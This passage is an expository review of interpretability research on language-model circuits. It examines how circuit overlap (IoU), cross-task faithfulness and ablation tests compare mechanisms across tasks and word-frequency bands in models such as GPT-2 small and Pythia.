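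The results of the functional tests also depended on which output symbols were counted. The copy circuit scored 0.64 on swap when averaged over the whole output, but 0.01 on only the symbols where copying and swapping give different answers. Swapping leaves the middle of a string unchanged, so a circuit that only copies gets most of a long string right.

Part of that 0.01 may come from the ablation. When they ran the copy circuit on swap, they replaced the ablated neurons' activations with averages from copy prompts, which all contain the instruction to copy. The rest of the model may therefore have been signalling "copy" throughout the test.

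The repeat circuit, which outputs a string twice, was 90% accurate when run on the copying task, but the copy circuit couldn't repeat. IoU can't show this asymmetry because it is the same whichever circuit comes first. The copy circuit was the smallest of the ten and lay largely inside the others, which fits the idea that the larger circuits contain a copying step.

Mondorf and colleagues also merged circuits. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform echo, which copies a string and adds its last symbol again, but the two together did so with 78% accuracy. They see this as a sign of some modularity. However, a merged circuit is also larger and therefore closer to the full model, which performs echo almost perfectly. Some of the improvement might come from size alone, and adding as many random neurons to the repeat circuit as the merge added would show how much.

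## Running one task's circuit on another task

The string-edit experiments ran each circuit on other operations, in a small model trained for the purpose. Hanna and colleagues had already tried this on nine tasks in GPT-2 small in 2024, to test how well overlap predicts the result. They assumed that if the model solves two tasks with the same mechanism, each task's circuit should also work on the other task. They call a circuit's score on another task cross-task faithfulness.

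### What moves between tasks

Running one task's circuit on another task transfers only the list of edges. When the hypernymy circuit is run on the Capital–Country task, for example, the clean prompt is "Tirana, the capital of", and the corrupted prompt names another capital, such as Brasilia. Edges outside the hypernymy circuit take their values from the Brasilia prompt. In *Circuit Compositions*, the replacement values came from the circuit's own task instead.

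Hanna and colleagues normalise the result twice. They first rescale it so that the target task's corrupted score is 0 and its clean score is 1, as they do for ordinary faithfulness, and then divide by the rescaled score of the target task's own circuit. If a borrowed circuit scores 0.51 and the task's own circuit scores 0.85 after rescaling, the cross-task faithfulness is 0.60. A value of 1 means the borrowed circuit does as well as the task's own circuit, which may still perform worse than the full model.

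Each task's circuit was the smallest one found with a faithfulness of at least 85%. These circuits came from either activation patching or EAP-IG with KL divergence as the loss.

Their six original tasks might not have included any pair with circuits that work on each other's task, which would have left nothing for overlap to predict. They therefore added three close relatives of existing tasks:

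- Greater-Than (Price), with prompts like "The ring's price ranges from $ 1741 to $ 17".
- Greater-Than (Sequence), with prompts like "1629, 1671, 1692, 1741, 17".
- Country–Capital, which asks for Tirana after "Albania, whose capital".

### Nine tasks in GPT-2 small

| Pair of tasks | Node IoU | Edge IoU | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any two Greater-Than tasks | 0.6 or more | About 0.4 | High both ways |
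| Capital–Country and Country–Capital | 0.6 or more | About 0.4 | High both ways |
| Hypernymy and Capital–Country | 0.58 | Well below 0.4 | 0.61 for the hypernymy circuit on capitals, 0.2 for the reverse |
| Most other pairs | 0.25 or more | Often 0.05 to 0.15 | Near zero |

Across all pairs, cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. A straight line fitted to node overlap explained 74% of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap didn't improve the fit. This is good evidence that overlap helps predict function, at least over the full range from unrelated tasks to near-copies.

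But much of the correlation probably comes from the difference between related and unrelated tasks. Nine tasks give 72 pairings of one task's circuit with another task. The eight pairings among the Greater-Than tasks or between the two capital tasks score high on both measures, and most of the rest score low on both. Data like these produce a high correlation even if overlap predicts nothing within either group. Hanna and colleagues chose the three extra tasks because they expected them to transfer, so the correlation depends partly on that choice.

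Researchers are more likely to need a prediction when overlap is moderate, but overlap predicts faithfulness poorly in that range. Hypernymy and Capital–Country have a node IoU of 0.58, but faithfulness is 0.61 in one direction and 0.2 in the other. A formula that uses only IoU has to predict the same score for both directions, so its best guess would be the midpoint, about 0.4, which is off by about 0.2 each way. Greater-Than (Price) and Greater-Than (Sequence) have only a slightly higher node IoU, 0.64, yet both of their circuits transfer well.

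Edge overlap distinguishes these two cases, since hypernymy shares far fewer edges with the capital task than the Greater-Than tasks share with each other. But we would expect poor transfer in both directions from such low overlap, which is wrong when the hypernymy circuit is run on the capital task.

The score of 0.61 is also less impressive when converted to logits. The model's logit difference is 6.12 on clean Capital–Country prompts and −6.72 on corrupted ones. If the task's own circuit has a faithfulness between 85% and 100%, a relative score of 0.61 corresponds to a logit difference between about −0.1 and 1.1. The hypernymy circuit undoes most of the corrupted prompt's effect, but it gives the right country only a small lead, or none.

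### How much overlap chance produces

To test whether two circuits overlap more than random ones would, Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution. Suppose the model has N nodes and the two circuits have n and K of them. If someone draws the n nodes at random, the probability that exactly k of them also belong to the other circuit is

**P(k) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)**

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The p-value is the sum of these probabilities for the observed k and every larger number. The same formula works for edges.

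Chance overlap can be high for nodes. GPT-2 small has 157 nodes, not counting the output, which belongs to every circuit. Two random circuits of 80 nodes share about 80 × 80/157, or 41, and contain about 119 different nodes between them, so their IoU is about 0.34. Two circuits of this size would have to share about 49 nodes, an IoU of 0.44, to reach p < 0.01. If the circuits are large, the IoU of 0.25 that Hanna and colleagues found for even the least similar pairs could therefore be due to chance.

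A significant result doesn't show that two tasks share a mechanism either, because the test assumes every node is equally likely to enter a circuit, but some nodes appear in almost every task's circuit.

Overlap also depends on the search method. Li and Subramani found circuits for the same tasks with both EAP-IG and relevance patching, another gradient-based method. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

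### Counting in one direction

IoU is the same in both directions, so Hanna and colleagues also tried recall, the share of one circuit's nodes or edges that the other contains. If circuit 1 contains everything in circuit 2, its recall is 1, however large circuit 1 is. One might expect circuit 1 to do circuit 2's task.

Recall reproduced part of the pattern. The hypernymy circuit is much larger than the others and covers many of them, which matches its moderate faithfulness on subject–verb agreement, gender bias and capitals. But recall also introduced new errors, such as making hypernymy and the Greater-Than tasks look much more alike than cross-task faithfulness did.

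Circuit size explains many of these errors. A random circuit with 80 of the 157 nodes contains, on average, 51% of the nodes of any other circuit, whatever the tasks are. Recall also weights every part equally.

Weighting the edges by importance is meant to fix this last problem. Weighted recall is the total score of the shared edges divided by the total score of all edges in the second circuit. Suppose the edge from the input to MLP 0 has a score of 5 and nine other edges have scores of 0.5 each. A circuit that lacks only the first edge has a plain recall of 0.9 and a weighted recall of 4.5/9.5, or 0.47. If every other edge depends on MLP 0, the circuit's faithfulness is 0. Weighted recall is closer to this than plain recall, but it is still too high because it adds up the edges' contributions separately, even though edges along a path only work together.

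Hanna and colleagues (2025) also consider a more ambitious measure, weighted graph edit distance, which takes the difference between each edge's scores on the two tasks and adds up these differences over every edge in the model. The scores first have to be put on a common scale, since each task has its own. Because the measure uses every edge, it doesn't require deciding which edges belong to each circuit. They also tried treating each task's scores as a vector and measuring the angle between the vectors. In their pilot experiments, measures of this kind made all the circuits look alike.

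They argue that cross-task faithfulness automatically weights edges by importance, because including an important edge improves the borrowed circuit's performance much more than including a minor one. Running the circuit also captures how edges depend on each other, which a sum of edge scores does not. Researchers have since used the same test within one task to compare circuits for rare and common words.

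### Grammar and reasoning in five larger models

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna and colleagues applied overlap and cross-task faithfulness to a question from neuroscience. Some neuroscientists hold that the human brain has a language network separate from the regions for reasoning and world knowledge. Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues suggested in 2024 that language models might benefit from a similar division. They distinguish formal competence (getting the form of language right) from functional competence (using language to reason or to recall facts).

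Hanna and colleagues chose five tasks of each kind. The formal tasks were:

- subject–verb agreement
- gendered pronouns
- hypernymy
- choosing between "never" and "ever"
- forming the plural or singular of an invented word, such as "trult"

The functional tasks were IOI, coloured objects, Greater-Than, capitals (tested in both directions) and entity tracking, in which the model has to identify which object is in which box.

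The study found a circuit for each task in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. If the models had a separate network for formal tasks, the circuits for those tasks should resemble each other and differ from the circuits for functional tasks.

| Pair of tasks | Median edge IoU | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
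| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

Overlap gave little support for a separate formal network. When Hanna and colleagues grouped the tasks by how much each overlapped with the others, the groups did not match the division between formal tasks and the rest. Agreement, "never"/"ever" and invented words formed a cluster, but it merged next with Greater-Than. IOI, coloured objects and entity tracking formed another, which merged with hypernymy.

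Cross-task faithfulness did separate formal tasks from functional ones. Grouping tasks by which circuits performed them best put all five formal tasks in one cluster. The functional tasks fell outside it, and the two capital tasks formed their own cluster. Overlap and cross-task faithfulness also gave different results for particular tasks. IOI, coloured objects and entity tracking had an average IoU of 0.27, high for this study, but they stood out much less clearly as a group on cross-task faithfulness.

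Someone who measured only overlap would have reported no division. But the absolute numbers are small on both measures. A typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the behaviour on another formal task, which supports some similarity between formal tasks but falls far short of showing that one network does all of them. Hanna and colleagues are similarly cautious about the edge-level medians. The separation became clearer when they used nodes or single neurons as the units, although node circuits took up about a quarter of the model, which makes transfer easier.

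Every circuit included every MLP block, and most of the edges shared by all the circuits ran from one MLP block to another. These edges spanned the full depth of the model, so they weren't just an early stage that processes the input words. Removing them cut each circuit to half its size or less, but lowered the median IoU only from 0.11 to 0.10.

Language in the functional tasks' prompts can't fully explain the remaining overlap with the formal circuits. Hanna and colleagues checked this in Llama-3 8B with two tasks, simple sums and repeating the last of four random tokens. The circuits for these tasks still had an average IoU of 0.09 with the formal circuits.

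The overlaps in this study were small, but almost all were significant by the hypergeometric test. On average, the agreement circuit contained 0.71% of a model's edges and the coloured-objects circuit contained 3.00%. Random circuits of those sizes would have an IoU of about 0.006. Even if the larger circuit contained the smaller one, the IoU would be only 0.24.

### Large circuits transfer to many tasks

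A circuit that contained the whole model would be perfectly faithful on every task, but we would learn nothing from it about what the tasks share. Large circuits have part of the same advantage. In GPT-2 small, the hypernymy circuit worked on more tasks than any other, and it was by far the largest. In the 2025 study, the circuits for hypernymy and coloured objects did best on other tasks, and both were again large. Size isn't enough by itself, though, since the entity-tracking circuit was also large and transferred poorly.

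To control for circuit size, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, kept the top 2.5% of edges for each of ten tasks in five models, then repeated the comparison with the top 5%. The tasks include sums written in digits, the same sums in words, converting expressions between digits and words, and three formal tasks like those of Hanna and colleagues. In two parsing tasks, the model must identify either the part of an expression to calculate first or the word that heads the innermost phrase of a short sentence.

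Some circuits transferred well under this control. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums in digits scored 0.53 on sums in words, compared with 0.57 for that task's own circuit. In the other direction, the circuit for sums in words scored 0.61 on sums in digits, compared with 0.60 for that task's own circuit. These figures are normalised only by the clean and corrupted scores. Circuit size can't explain a match this close, and neither can vocabulary, because the two tasks' prompts use completely different words.

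Transfer was also asymmetric between two circuits of equal size in Qwen3-4B. The agreement circuit scored 0.60 on gendered pronouns, while the pronoun circuit scored 0.09 on agreement. The size difference between the hypernymy and capital circuits may therefore only partly explain why one transfers better than the other.

However, circuits of equal size may not be equally good. At 2.5% of the edges in Qwen3-8B, the circuits' scores on their own tasks ranged from 0.57 to 1.13. At a fixed size, some circuits lack edges they need, while others include unnecessary ones. Kisako and colleagues suspect that the circuits for spelling out expressions, which also did fairly well on sums, had unnecessary edges. When they instead used the smallest circuit that reached 85% on its own task, the spelling-out circuits did worse on sums.

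A researcher can match circuits by size or by faithfulness, but usually not by both, so it makes sense to report how transfer changes over a range of sizes. For Qwen3-8B, the broad separation between arithmetic and language held in all three versions, so it doesn't depend on how the circuits are matched.

### The target task sets the scale

Signals outside the circuit come from the corrupted prompt, so they carry any information it shares with the clean one. On Capital–Country, the two prompts differ in a single name, and both call for a country next. The outside signals already carry the information that "the capital of" calls for a country, so the borrowed circuit only has to use the identity of the changed word. On hypernymy, the prompts also differ in one noun, and the model again has to retrieve a property of it. Hanna and colleagues think this common step explains why the two circuits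 share so many nodes, and they attribute the transfer to the hypernymy circuit's larger size. The closely matched prompts may also help. If the corrupted prompts changed the request as well as the name, the hypernymy circuit would have to do more, and its score on Capital–Country might fall.

The Greater-Than tasks are even more closely matched, because the corrupted prompt in all three contains the number 01. Their circuits may transfer well because the model compares numbers the same way in each task, but the transfer may also depend on the shared corruption. Running the circuits with a different start number in the corrupted prompts would test this.

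The score on some target tasks is so lenient that almost any circuit does well, as Kisako and colleagues' results for arithmetic parsing clearly show. The clean prompt asks for the first term to calculate in an expression like "6 + 2 * 5", and the corrupted prompt has the same numbers with the multiplication at the other end. The table shows how four circuits of equal size scored on this task.

| Model | Task's own circuit | Sums in digits | Gendered pronouns | Sentence parsing |
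|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.21 | −0.04 |

On the task of finding the first multiplication, the pronoun circuit does about as well as the circuit for sums, and in Qwen3-1.7B the pronoun circuit reaches 91% of the score of the task's own circuit. Choosing between "he" and "she" seems unlikely to use the same mechanism as finding the first multiplication. The similar score of the circuit for sums is therefore not evidence of a shared mechanism, even though working out a sum might seem to require finding the first multiplication.

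Dividing by the score of the task's own circuit makes the problem worse, because that score is low here. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums scores 0.36 on this task and the task's own circuit scores 0.57, a ratio of 63%. But the three formal circuits average about 0.32 on the same task. If we measure from 0.32 instead of zero, the circuit for sums gets only about 15% of the way to the score of the task's own circuit.

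Part of the leniency comes from scoring only the first token of the answer. The full answer to the example is "2 * 5", but the score compares only "2" with "6", the first token of the corrupted prompt's answer. When Kisako and colleagues rescored the circuits in Qwen3-8B on complete answers, the three formal circuits scored lower on arithmetic parsing, as one would expect if first-token scoring had been too lenient. The circuits had still been found using first-token scores, however. *Circuit Compositions* addressed a similar problem by scoring only the symbols where the two tasks' answers differ.

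The baseline cross-task score varies by task. In Qwen3-8B, the three formal circuits score between 0.23 and 0.29 on sums written in digits, but no arithmetic circuit scores above 0.05 on gendered pronouns. A cross-task score of 0.25 would therefore be normal on sums but surprisingly high on pronouns.

This complicates the conclusion that arithmetic and language use largely separate circuits. The formal circuits' scores on sums may be due to general-purpose components and an easy test, or to something that grammar and arithmetic really share. We can't tell which by comparing the formal circuits with one another, because the question is whether they are similar to arithmetic circuits.

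Random circuits could provide an independent baseline, but they have to be realistic. If someone picks 2.5% of a model's edges at random, the edge from the input to MLP 0 will be included only one time in 40. Most such circuits would fail just because they lack that edge, and any real circuit would beat them. A better control would keep the edges that all tasks use and pick only the rest at random.

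Li and Subramani use a stricter control of this kind in their ablation tests. They compare each circuit with random nodes from outside it, matched in number and type, so if a circuit has five MLP blocks, the random set has five other MLP blocks. This works less well when circuits take up most of the available blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, a circuit with 10% of the nodes has about 23 nodes, nearly all of them MLP blocks, and the model has only 26 MLP blocks in total, so hardly any are left for a matched set.

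### Whether the shared parts do the same job

Even a high score against a good baseline doesn't prove that the parts do the same thing in both tasks. The test measures only the output, and a circuit can produce the right output through different paths for different prompts. A circuit might also score well because it leaves out parts that would lower the score. Hanna and colleagues point out that this risk is greater across tasks than within one. Selecting edges by absolute score doesn't prevent it, because an edge that lowers the score on the target task may have had no effect on the task used to find the circuit.

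A score above 1 is a warning sign, because it means the circuit favoured the right answer more strongly than the whole model did. In Gemma-2-2B, the circuit for turning a spelled-out expression into a formula scored 1.14 on sentence parsing, while the parsing circuit scored only 0.20 on the formula task. The formula circuit probably doesn't parse sentences better than the full model. Both tasks involve carrying an item from the prompt to the output, and the circuit may do that while leaving out whatever weakens the full model's preference for the right answer.

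Ablating one task's circuit, instead of everything outside it, tests whether disrupting that circuit harms performance on another task. Hanna and colleagues compare cross-task faithfulness to experiments in which people perform two tasks at once and do worse if both tasks need the same part of the brain. The comparison fits circuit ablation better, because those experiments also test whether disrupting the resources one task uses harms the other.

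Li and Subramani compared pairs of tasks by separately ablating the nodes in both circuits and the nodes in only one. Ablating the shared nodes did the most damage on every task except addition. Ablating the nodes found only in one task's circuit generally harmed the other tasks about as much as that task. For addition, though, it removed 95% of the accuracy on sums and only 25% on the other tasks. Addition therefore seems to depend on some nodes of its own as well as on the shared ones.

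Running one task's circuit on another shows which tasks need the shared parts, but finding out what those parts do requires examining each one. In Llama-3.2-3B, three attention heads belonged to the circuits for all six tasks. One directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. The other two attended to the words that mattered for each task. Two tasks could share all three heads and be no more alike than two tasks picked at random.

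Merullo and colleagues ran a stronger test by using the IOI circuit to predict how mover heads would respond on the coloured objects task. The Greater-Than tasks would suit a similar experiment. When GPT-2 small reads about a war that began in 1741, one could replace the signals of the shared heads with those from a prompt about a ring that costs at least $1780. If these heads represent the lower limit in the same way for years and prices, the model should now prefer end years after 1780. If its preferences stay the same or change in some other way, the high cross-task faithfulness must have another explanation.

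## Different circuits for rare and common words that do the same work

Two circuits that share few edges may still use the same mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words in the prompts were. In their largest model, circuits for words of different frequency had an average edge IoU of only 0.37, but they largely worked on each other's prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this phantom specialization, meaning that the circuits differ in structure but show no reliable sign of doing different work.

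### One copying task, four levels of word frequency

In the Literal Sequence Copying task, the prompt contains five unrelated words, a target word, ten more unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model should continue with the target. In a shortened version, "river cotton lamp … river cotton" should lead to "lamp". The words don't form a meaningful text, so researchers can swap common words for rare ones without changing what the model has to do. The corrupted prompt replaces the repeated words with random ones, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

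Bayat Makou and colleagues used models from Pythia, a family of open language models. Pythia's training text, roughly 300 billion tokens, is public, so they could count how often each token occurs in it. They sorted words into bands by frequency.

| Band | Occurrences per million tokens |
|---|---|
| Low | 1.3–4.5 |
| Medium | 4.5–15 |
| High | 15–54 |
| Very high | 54–186 |

In the first four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from the same frequency band. Rare words tend to be longer and are more often capitalised, so the researchers used only lowercase words and gave every band the same mix of lengths, which left 703 words in each. The fifth condition, the control, samples words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency.

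They ran ACDC, which searches for a circuit by ablating edges one at a time, on five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They extracted three circuits for each model and condition, each from fresh words and new prompts, for a total of 75 (5 models × 5 conditions × 3 circuits). For each model, they chose the ACDC threshold on the control and used it for every condition, so a difference between bands can't come from tuning the threshold to each band.

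The four larger models copied the right word at least 92.9% of the time in every band. Pythia-70M did so only 30% of the time on the rarest words and 67% on the most common, so its results are harder to interpret. In the larger models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the model's accuracy on its own band. Ablating only the circuit reduced accuracy to zero for 69 of the 75 circuits and to less than half a percent for the others.

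### Low overlap, even between repeats

These overlaps have a baseline, unlike the 78% overlap reported by Merullo and colleagues. Comparing the three draws within each condition shows how much two circuits overlap when both the task and the word frequency stay the same.

| Model | Edge IoU, same band | Edge IoU, different bands | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.032 |
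| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.019 |

Circuits for different frequency bands have an IoU of 0.366, only slightly below the 0.385 for two circuits from the same band (last column). The gap is statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps, but most of the disagreement is present even when frequency doesn't change.

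Extracting only one circuit per band would have produced other apparent signs of specialisation. In the four larger models, circuits were bigger for rare words than for common ones. Circuits in Pythia-1.4B averaged 2,567 edges in the low band and 2,024 in the very high band. Larger models also seemed more specialised. Edges found in all five conditions made up 74% of the average circuit in Pythia-70M and 27% in Pythia-1.4B.

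### Running each circuit on other bands

Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran every circuit on the test prompts of all five conditions. The table groups the low and medium bands as rare words and the high and very high bands as common words. The "own circuits" columns are averages of their results for single bands.

| Model | Common words: own circuits | Common words: rare-word circuits | Rare words: own circuits | Rare words: common-word circuits |
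|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 48.3% | 43.1% | 29.6% | 29.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 93.7% | 91.8% | 90.1% | 86.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 96.5% | 96.5% | 96.1% | 91.7% |
| Pythia-1B | 93.6% | 92.5% | 92.0% | 83.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 90.7% | 92.1% | 82.9% | 71.7% |

In the four larger models, rare-word circuits do about as well on common words as the circuits found for those words. On rare words, though, common-word circuits score 4 to 11 percentage points lower than rare-word circuits. Averaged over all conditions, a frequency band's own circuit scores only 1.6 to 2.9 points higher than circuits from other bands, but this average includes neighbouring bands and cases where another band's circuit did better.

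Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to circuit size, since the larger rare-word circuits contain most of the edges in the smaller common-word ones. Their results on a second task, subject–verb agreement, support this explanation, because the rare-word circuits there weren't consistently larger and the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. Comparing circuits with equal numbers of edges would test the explanation more directly. The common-word circuits in Pythia-1.4B have the largest shortfall, but they still copy 71.7% of rare words correctly, far more than one would expect if rare words needed their own mechanism.

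Overlap also does not predict transfer within a single model. When the five models are pooled, more overlap goes with worse transfer (r = −0.83), probably because the smallest model has the most similar circuits and the lowest accuracy. Many pooled correlations between structure and function disappeared or changed sign within individual models.

### The edges that most circuits share

To find out which edges matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues sorted them by how many of the five conditions they were selected in. They call the edges found in all five the universal core. The table shows average accuracy for the full model, the circuits, and the universal core alone.

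| Model | Full model | Circuits | Universal core |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 49% | 42% | 30% |
| Pythia-160M | 96% | 92% | 62% |
| Pythia-410M | 99% | 96% | 51% |
| Pythia-1B | 99% | 93% | 42% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 98% | 88% | 12% |

In the largest model, the universal core can hardly do the task, but the bands don't each need edges of their own. A looser core, made up of edges found in at least three of the five conditions, recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70M. Edges found in only one condition added almost nothing to this, and on their own they copied almost no words correctly. They were also unstable, since about nine in ten appeared in just one of a band's three draws.

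The study's main figure for transfer is harder to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues report adding each band's "band-specific" edges to the universal core and measuring the gain in accuracy. In Pythia-1.4B, the gain was 75.6 points on the band's own prompts and 73.3 on other prompts, so they put transfer efficiency at 97%. They define band-specific edges as those found in only one condition, but the gains don't fit that definition. The universal core alone has an accuracy of 12.4%, and adding 75.6 points gives 88.0%, the accuracy of the whole circuit. The sums match in the other four models too. The added edges therefore seem to be all of the circuit's edges outside the universal core. If so, the 97% is mostly another measure of how well whole circuits transfer.

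The percentage also depends on how weak the core is. In Pythia-70M, the own-band gain was 12.2 points and the other-band gain was 9.9, a transfer efficiency of 81%. The difference between the two gains is 2.3 points in both models. Efficiency looks better in the larger model only because 2.3 points is a smaller share of its larger gain.

The shared edges include the parts one would expect a copying mechanism to need. Earlier research had found that models copy sequences using previous-token heads, which record what word came before, and induction heads, which use that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what followed it. In Pythia-1.4B, 25 heads attend strongly from the end of the prompt to the target word, and all 25 are part of the universal core. The bands therefore share the main heads but differ in many of the edges that connect them.

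### How source-level evaluation hides the difference

Everything so far uses edge-level evaluation. An invented example shows how much can change under source-level evaluation, which keeps every outgoing edge of a circuit's source nodes.

Suppose that head A finds the earlier occurrence of the repeated words and signals its position to 20 later heads. If all these signals are corrupted, the best wrong answer scores 10 higher than the right one. Each later head that gets A's clean signal shifts this difference by 1 in the right answer's favor. ACDC extracts five circuits, one per condition, and each keeps 12 of A's 20 outgoing edges. Of the 20 edges, one is in all five circuits, 17 are in exactly three, and two are in exactly two. The circuits are otherwise identical, including the edges from the 20 heads to the output.

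| What the test keeps | Clean edges out of A | Right answer's lead |
|---|---|---|
| One condition's circuit | 12 | +2 |
| Edges in all five circuits | 1 | −9 |
| Edges in at least three circuits | 18 | +8 |
| Edges in all five circuits, source-level | 20 | +10 |

Each circuit gets the answer right, but pairs of circuits look quite different, with an average IoU of about 0.36 when counting only the edges out of A. The universal core contains just one of A's edges and fails, even though no circuit uses a special mechanism. The majority core succeeds. The universal core also succeeds under source-level evaluation, because including one edge out of A brings in the other 19.

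The real universal cores showed this effect. In Pythia-1.4B, their accuracy rose from 12% at the edge level to about 97% at the source level, and in Pythia-70M it rose by 22 percentage points. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that the looser test hides the pattern they found, and in one respect it must. If two circuits have different edges that start from the same nodes, source-level evaluation keeps the same connections for both, so it never tests the two sets of edges separately and can't show that they do the same work.

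But the 85 points don't measure how much a typical published score is inflated, because the universal core is deliberately incomplete. The complete circuits in Pythia-1.4B average 88% at the edge level, so source-level evaluation could add at most 12 points. The false impression that the circuits are functionally specialised comes from comparing their edges. Source-level evaluation probably wouldn't have created that impression, since the extra clean connections should help the circuits on every band, but it does hide how many edges a circuit is missing.

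### Swapping internal states between prompts

A circuit for one frequency band might get the right answer on another band by using different internal representations. To check for this, Bayat Makou and colleagues ran an interchange intervention on the full model. They ran the model on a prompt from one band, saved the residual stream at the last word, and inserted it into a run on a prompt from another band. If the second run outputs the first prompt's target, the later layers can use the inserted state even though it came from words of a different frequency.

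In the four larger models, this happened at least 94% of the time for every pair of bands. The average rate for pairs from different bands was within 0.4 percentage points of the rate for pairs from the same band. The researchers take this as causal evidence that representations from different frequency bands are interchangeable.

The evidence is weaker than the percentages make it look because of where the swap was made. Each model's swap was at the layer with the highest success rate, which was the last layer in the three smallest models. After the last layer, the model only normalises the state and converts it to logits, so a state inserted there has to produce the answer from the prompt it came from, whatever mechanism computed it. In Pythia-1B and Pythia-1.4B, two layers remained after the swap, so the experiment shows that the final two layers can read the answer regardless of word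 frequency, but it gives little evidence of how earlier layers found the answer.

Earlier layers do treat rare words somewhat differently. The logit lens converts the residual stream to logits after each layer as if that layer were the last. Using it, Bayat Makou and colleagues found that predictions settle later for rare words, by under half a layer in Pythia-70M but by about seven of the 24 layers in Pythia-1.4B. They haven't found the cause. The delay is compatible with a single mechanism that needs more layers for rare words, and restricting the model to an extracted circuit barely changes the delay. Still, because of the delay, the claim of identical computation rests mainly on the transfer results.

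### A task with two separate rules

To check that their tests could find specialisation if it existed, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task in which a model has to use two rules. The first token of the prompt is a cue that determines which rule applies. Under one rule, the model has to find a word's earlier occurrence and copy what followed, and under the other it has to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a fixed table of word pairs that it memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can therefore have different right answers.

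They trained ten small four-layer transformers, seven of which learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they ablated either the attention heads or the MLP blocks in all but the first layer. In six of the seven models, ablating the heads impaired copying but not recall from the memorised table, and ablating the MLP blocks did the reverse. They searched for circuits only in these six.

| | Two rules, same model | Copying, different frequency bands |
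|---|---|---|
| Edge IoU, same condition | 0.79 | 0.39–0.80 |
| Edge IoU, different conditions | 0.21 | 0.37–0.76 |
| Transfer efficiency | −6% | 81–97% |

Circuits for one rule transferred almost perfectly to new prompts for the same rule. On prompts for the other rule, they ranked the correct answer above the one their own rule would give only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms when a model has them.

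Overlap also led to the right conclusion here. It fell from 0.79 within a rule to 0.21 between rules, a gap about 18 times the widest gap between frequency bands. The low IoU for the copying circuits was misleading without knowing how similar two circuits for the same condition would be. With repeated extractions as a baseline, overlap separates the two cases quite well.

The control is an easy case, though, because it uses small models trained for the purpose, in which one rule depends on attention heads and the other on MLP blocks. A large pretrained model might handle rare and common words through two mechanisms that share many parts, and Bayat Makou and colleagues concede that their control doesn't show they would detect two such mechanisms.

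### Subject–verb agreement

They repeated part of the study on subject-verb agreement. After "The curtains near the scaffold", the model should prefer "are" to "is", although the nearer noun is singular. The two nouns vary in frequency, but the possible answers are always "are" and "is", which are both common. For the main comparison they used three frequency bands, each with 117 pairs of singular and plural nouns and the same mix of word lengths.

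Circuits for different bands again differed but could largely replace one another. Their average edge IoU ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 depending on the model, compared with 0.59 to 0.91 for circuits from the same band. In Pythia-410M, circuits from different bands overlapped more than circuits from the same band. A band's own circuit outperformed one from another band by only 0.2 to 1.9 percentage points, a difference that was statistically significant only in Pythia-410M. Edges shared by at least three of the five conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

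This makes the result less likely to be specific to meaningless word lists. But the researchers didn't repeat the interchange interventions or the comparison of source-level with edge-level evaluation, so those findings still depend on one task.

### How small a difference the tests could miss

The copying experiment had an 80% chance of detecting an own-band advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points in accuracy, depending on the model, or about three to six prompts in a test set of 225. It could easily miss smaller effects. The true detection limits may be higher because the calculation treats the 15 comparisons per model as independent, although they come from only three draws and reuse the same circuits.

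The experiment detected an own-band advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues suspect that resample ablation produced it, because it disappeared under zero ablation, which replaces signals with zeros. But in the three largest models, zero ablation left the circuits almost unable to copy anything. The added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, so a 2-point difference could not have appeared. The comparison is informative only in Pythia-160M, where the edges raised accuracy by 12.7 points both on their own band and on the others.

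The mean ablation results don't clearly support the argument either. In the three largest models, the own-band advantage was 4.8 to 6.9 points under mean ablation, larger than under resampling. It wasn't statistically significant, but the estimates were also noisier, so the lack of significance doesn't show that the effect has gone away. A small frequency-specific contribution remains possible, but it would be far too small to account for circuits that differ in more than half of their edges.

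These tests would miss some kinds of specialisation, however large. ACDC either keeps an edge at all token positions or removes it at all of them. If rare and common words used the same edge at different positions, a borrowed circuit would keep it at both, and transfer would look perfect. When Bayat Makou and colleagues estimated each shared edge's importance separately at each position, they found slight but statistically reliable differences between bands. They didn't test whether these differences affect the answer. The circuits also treat each head as a single unit, so two bands could use different signals within the same head and still have the same circuit.

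### Spare routes and backup heads

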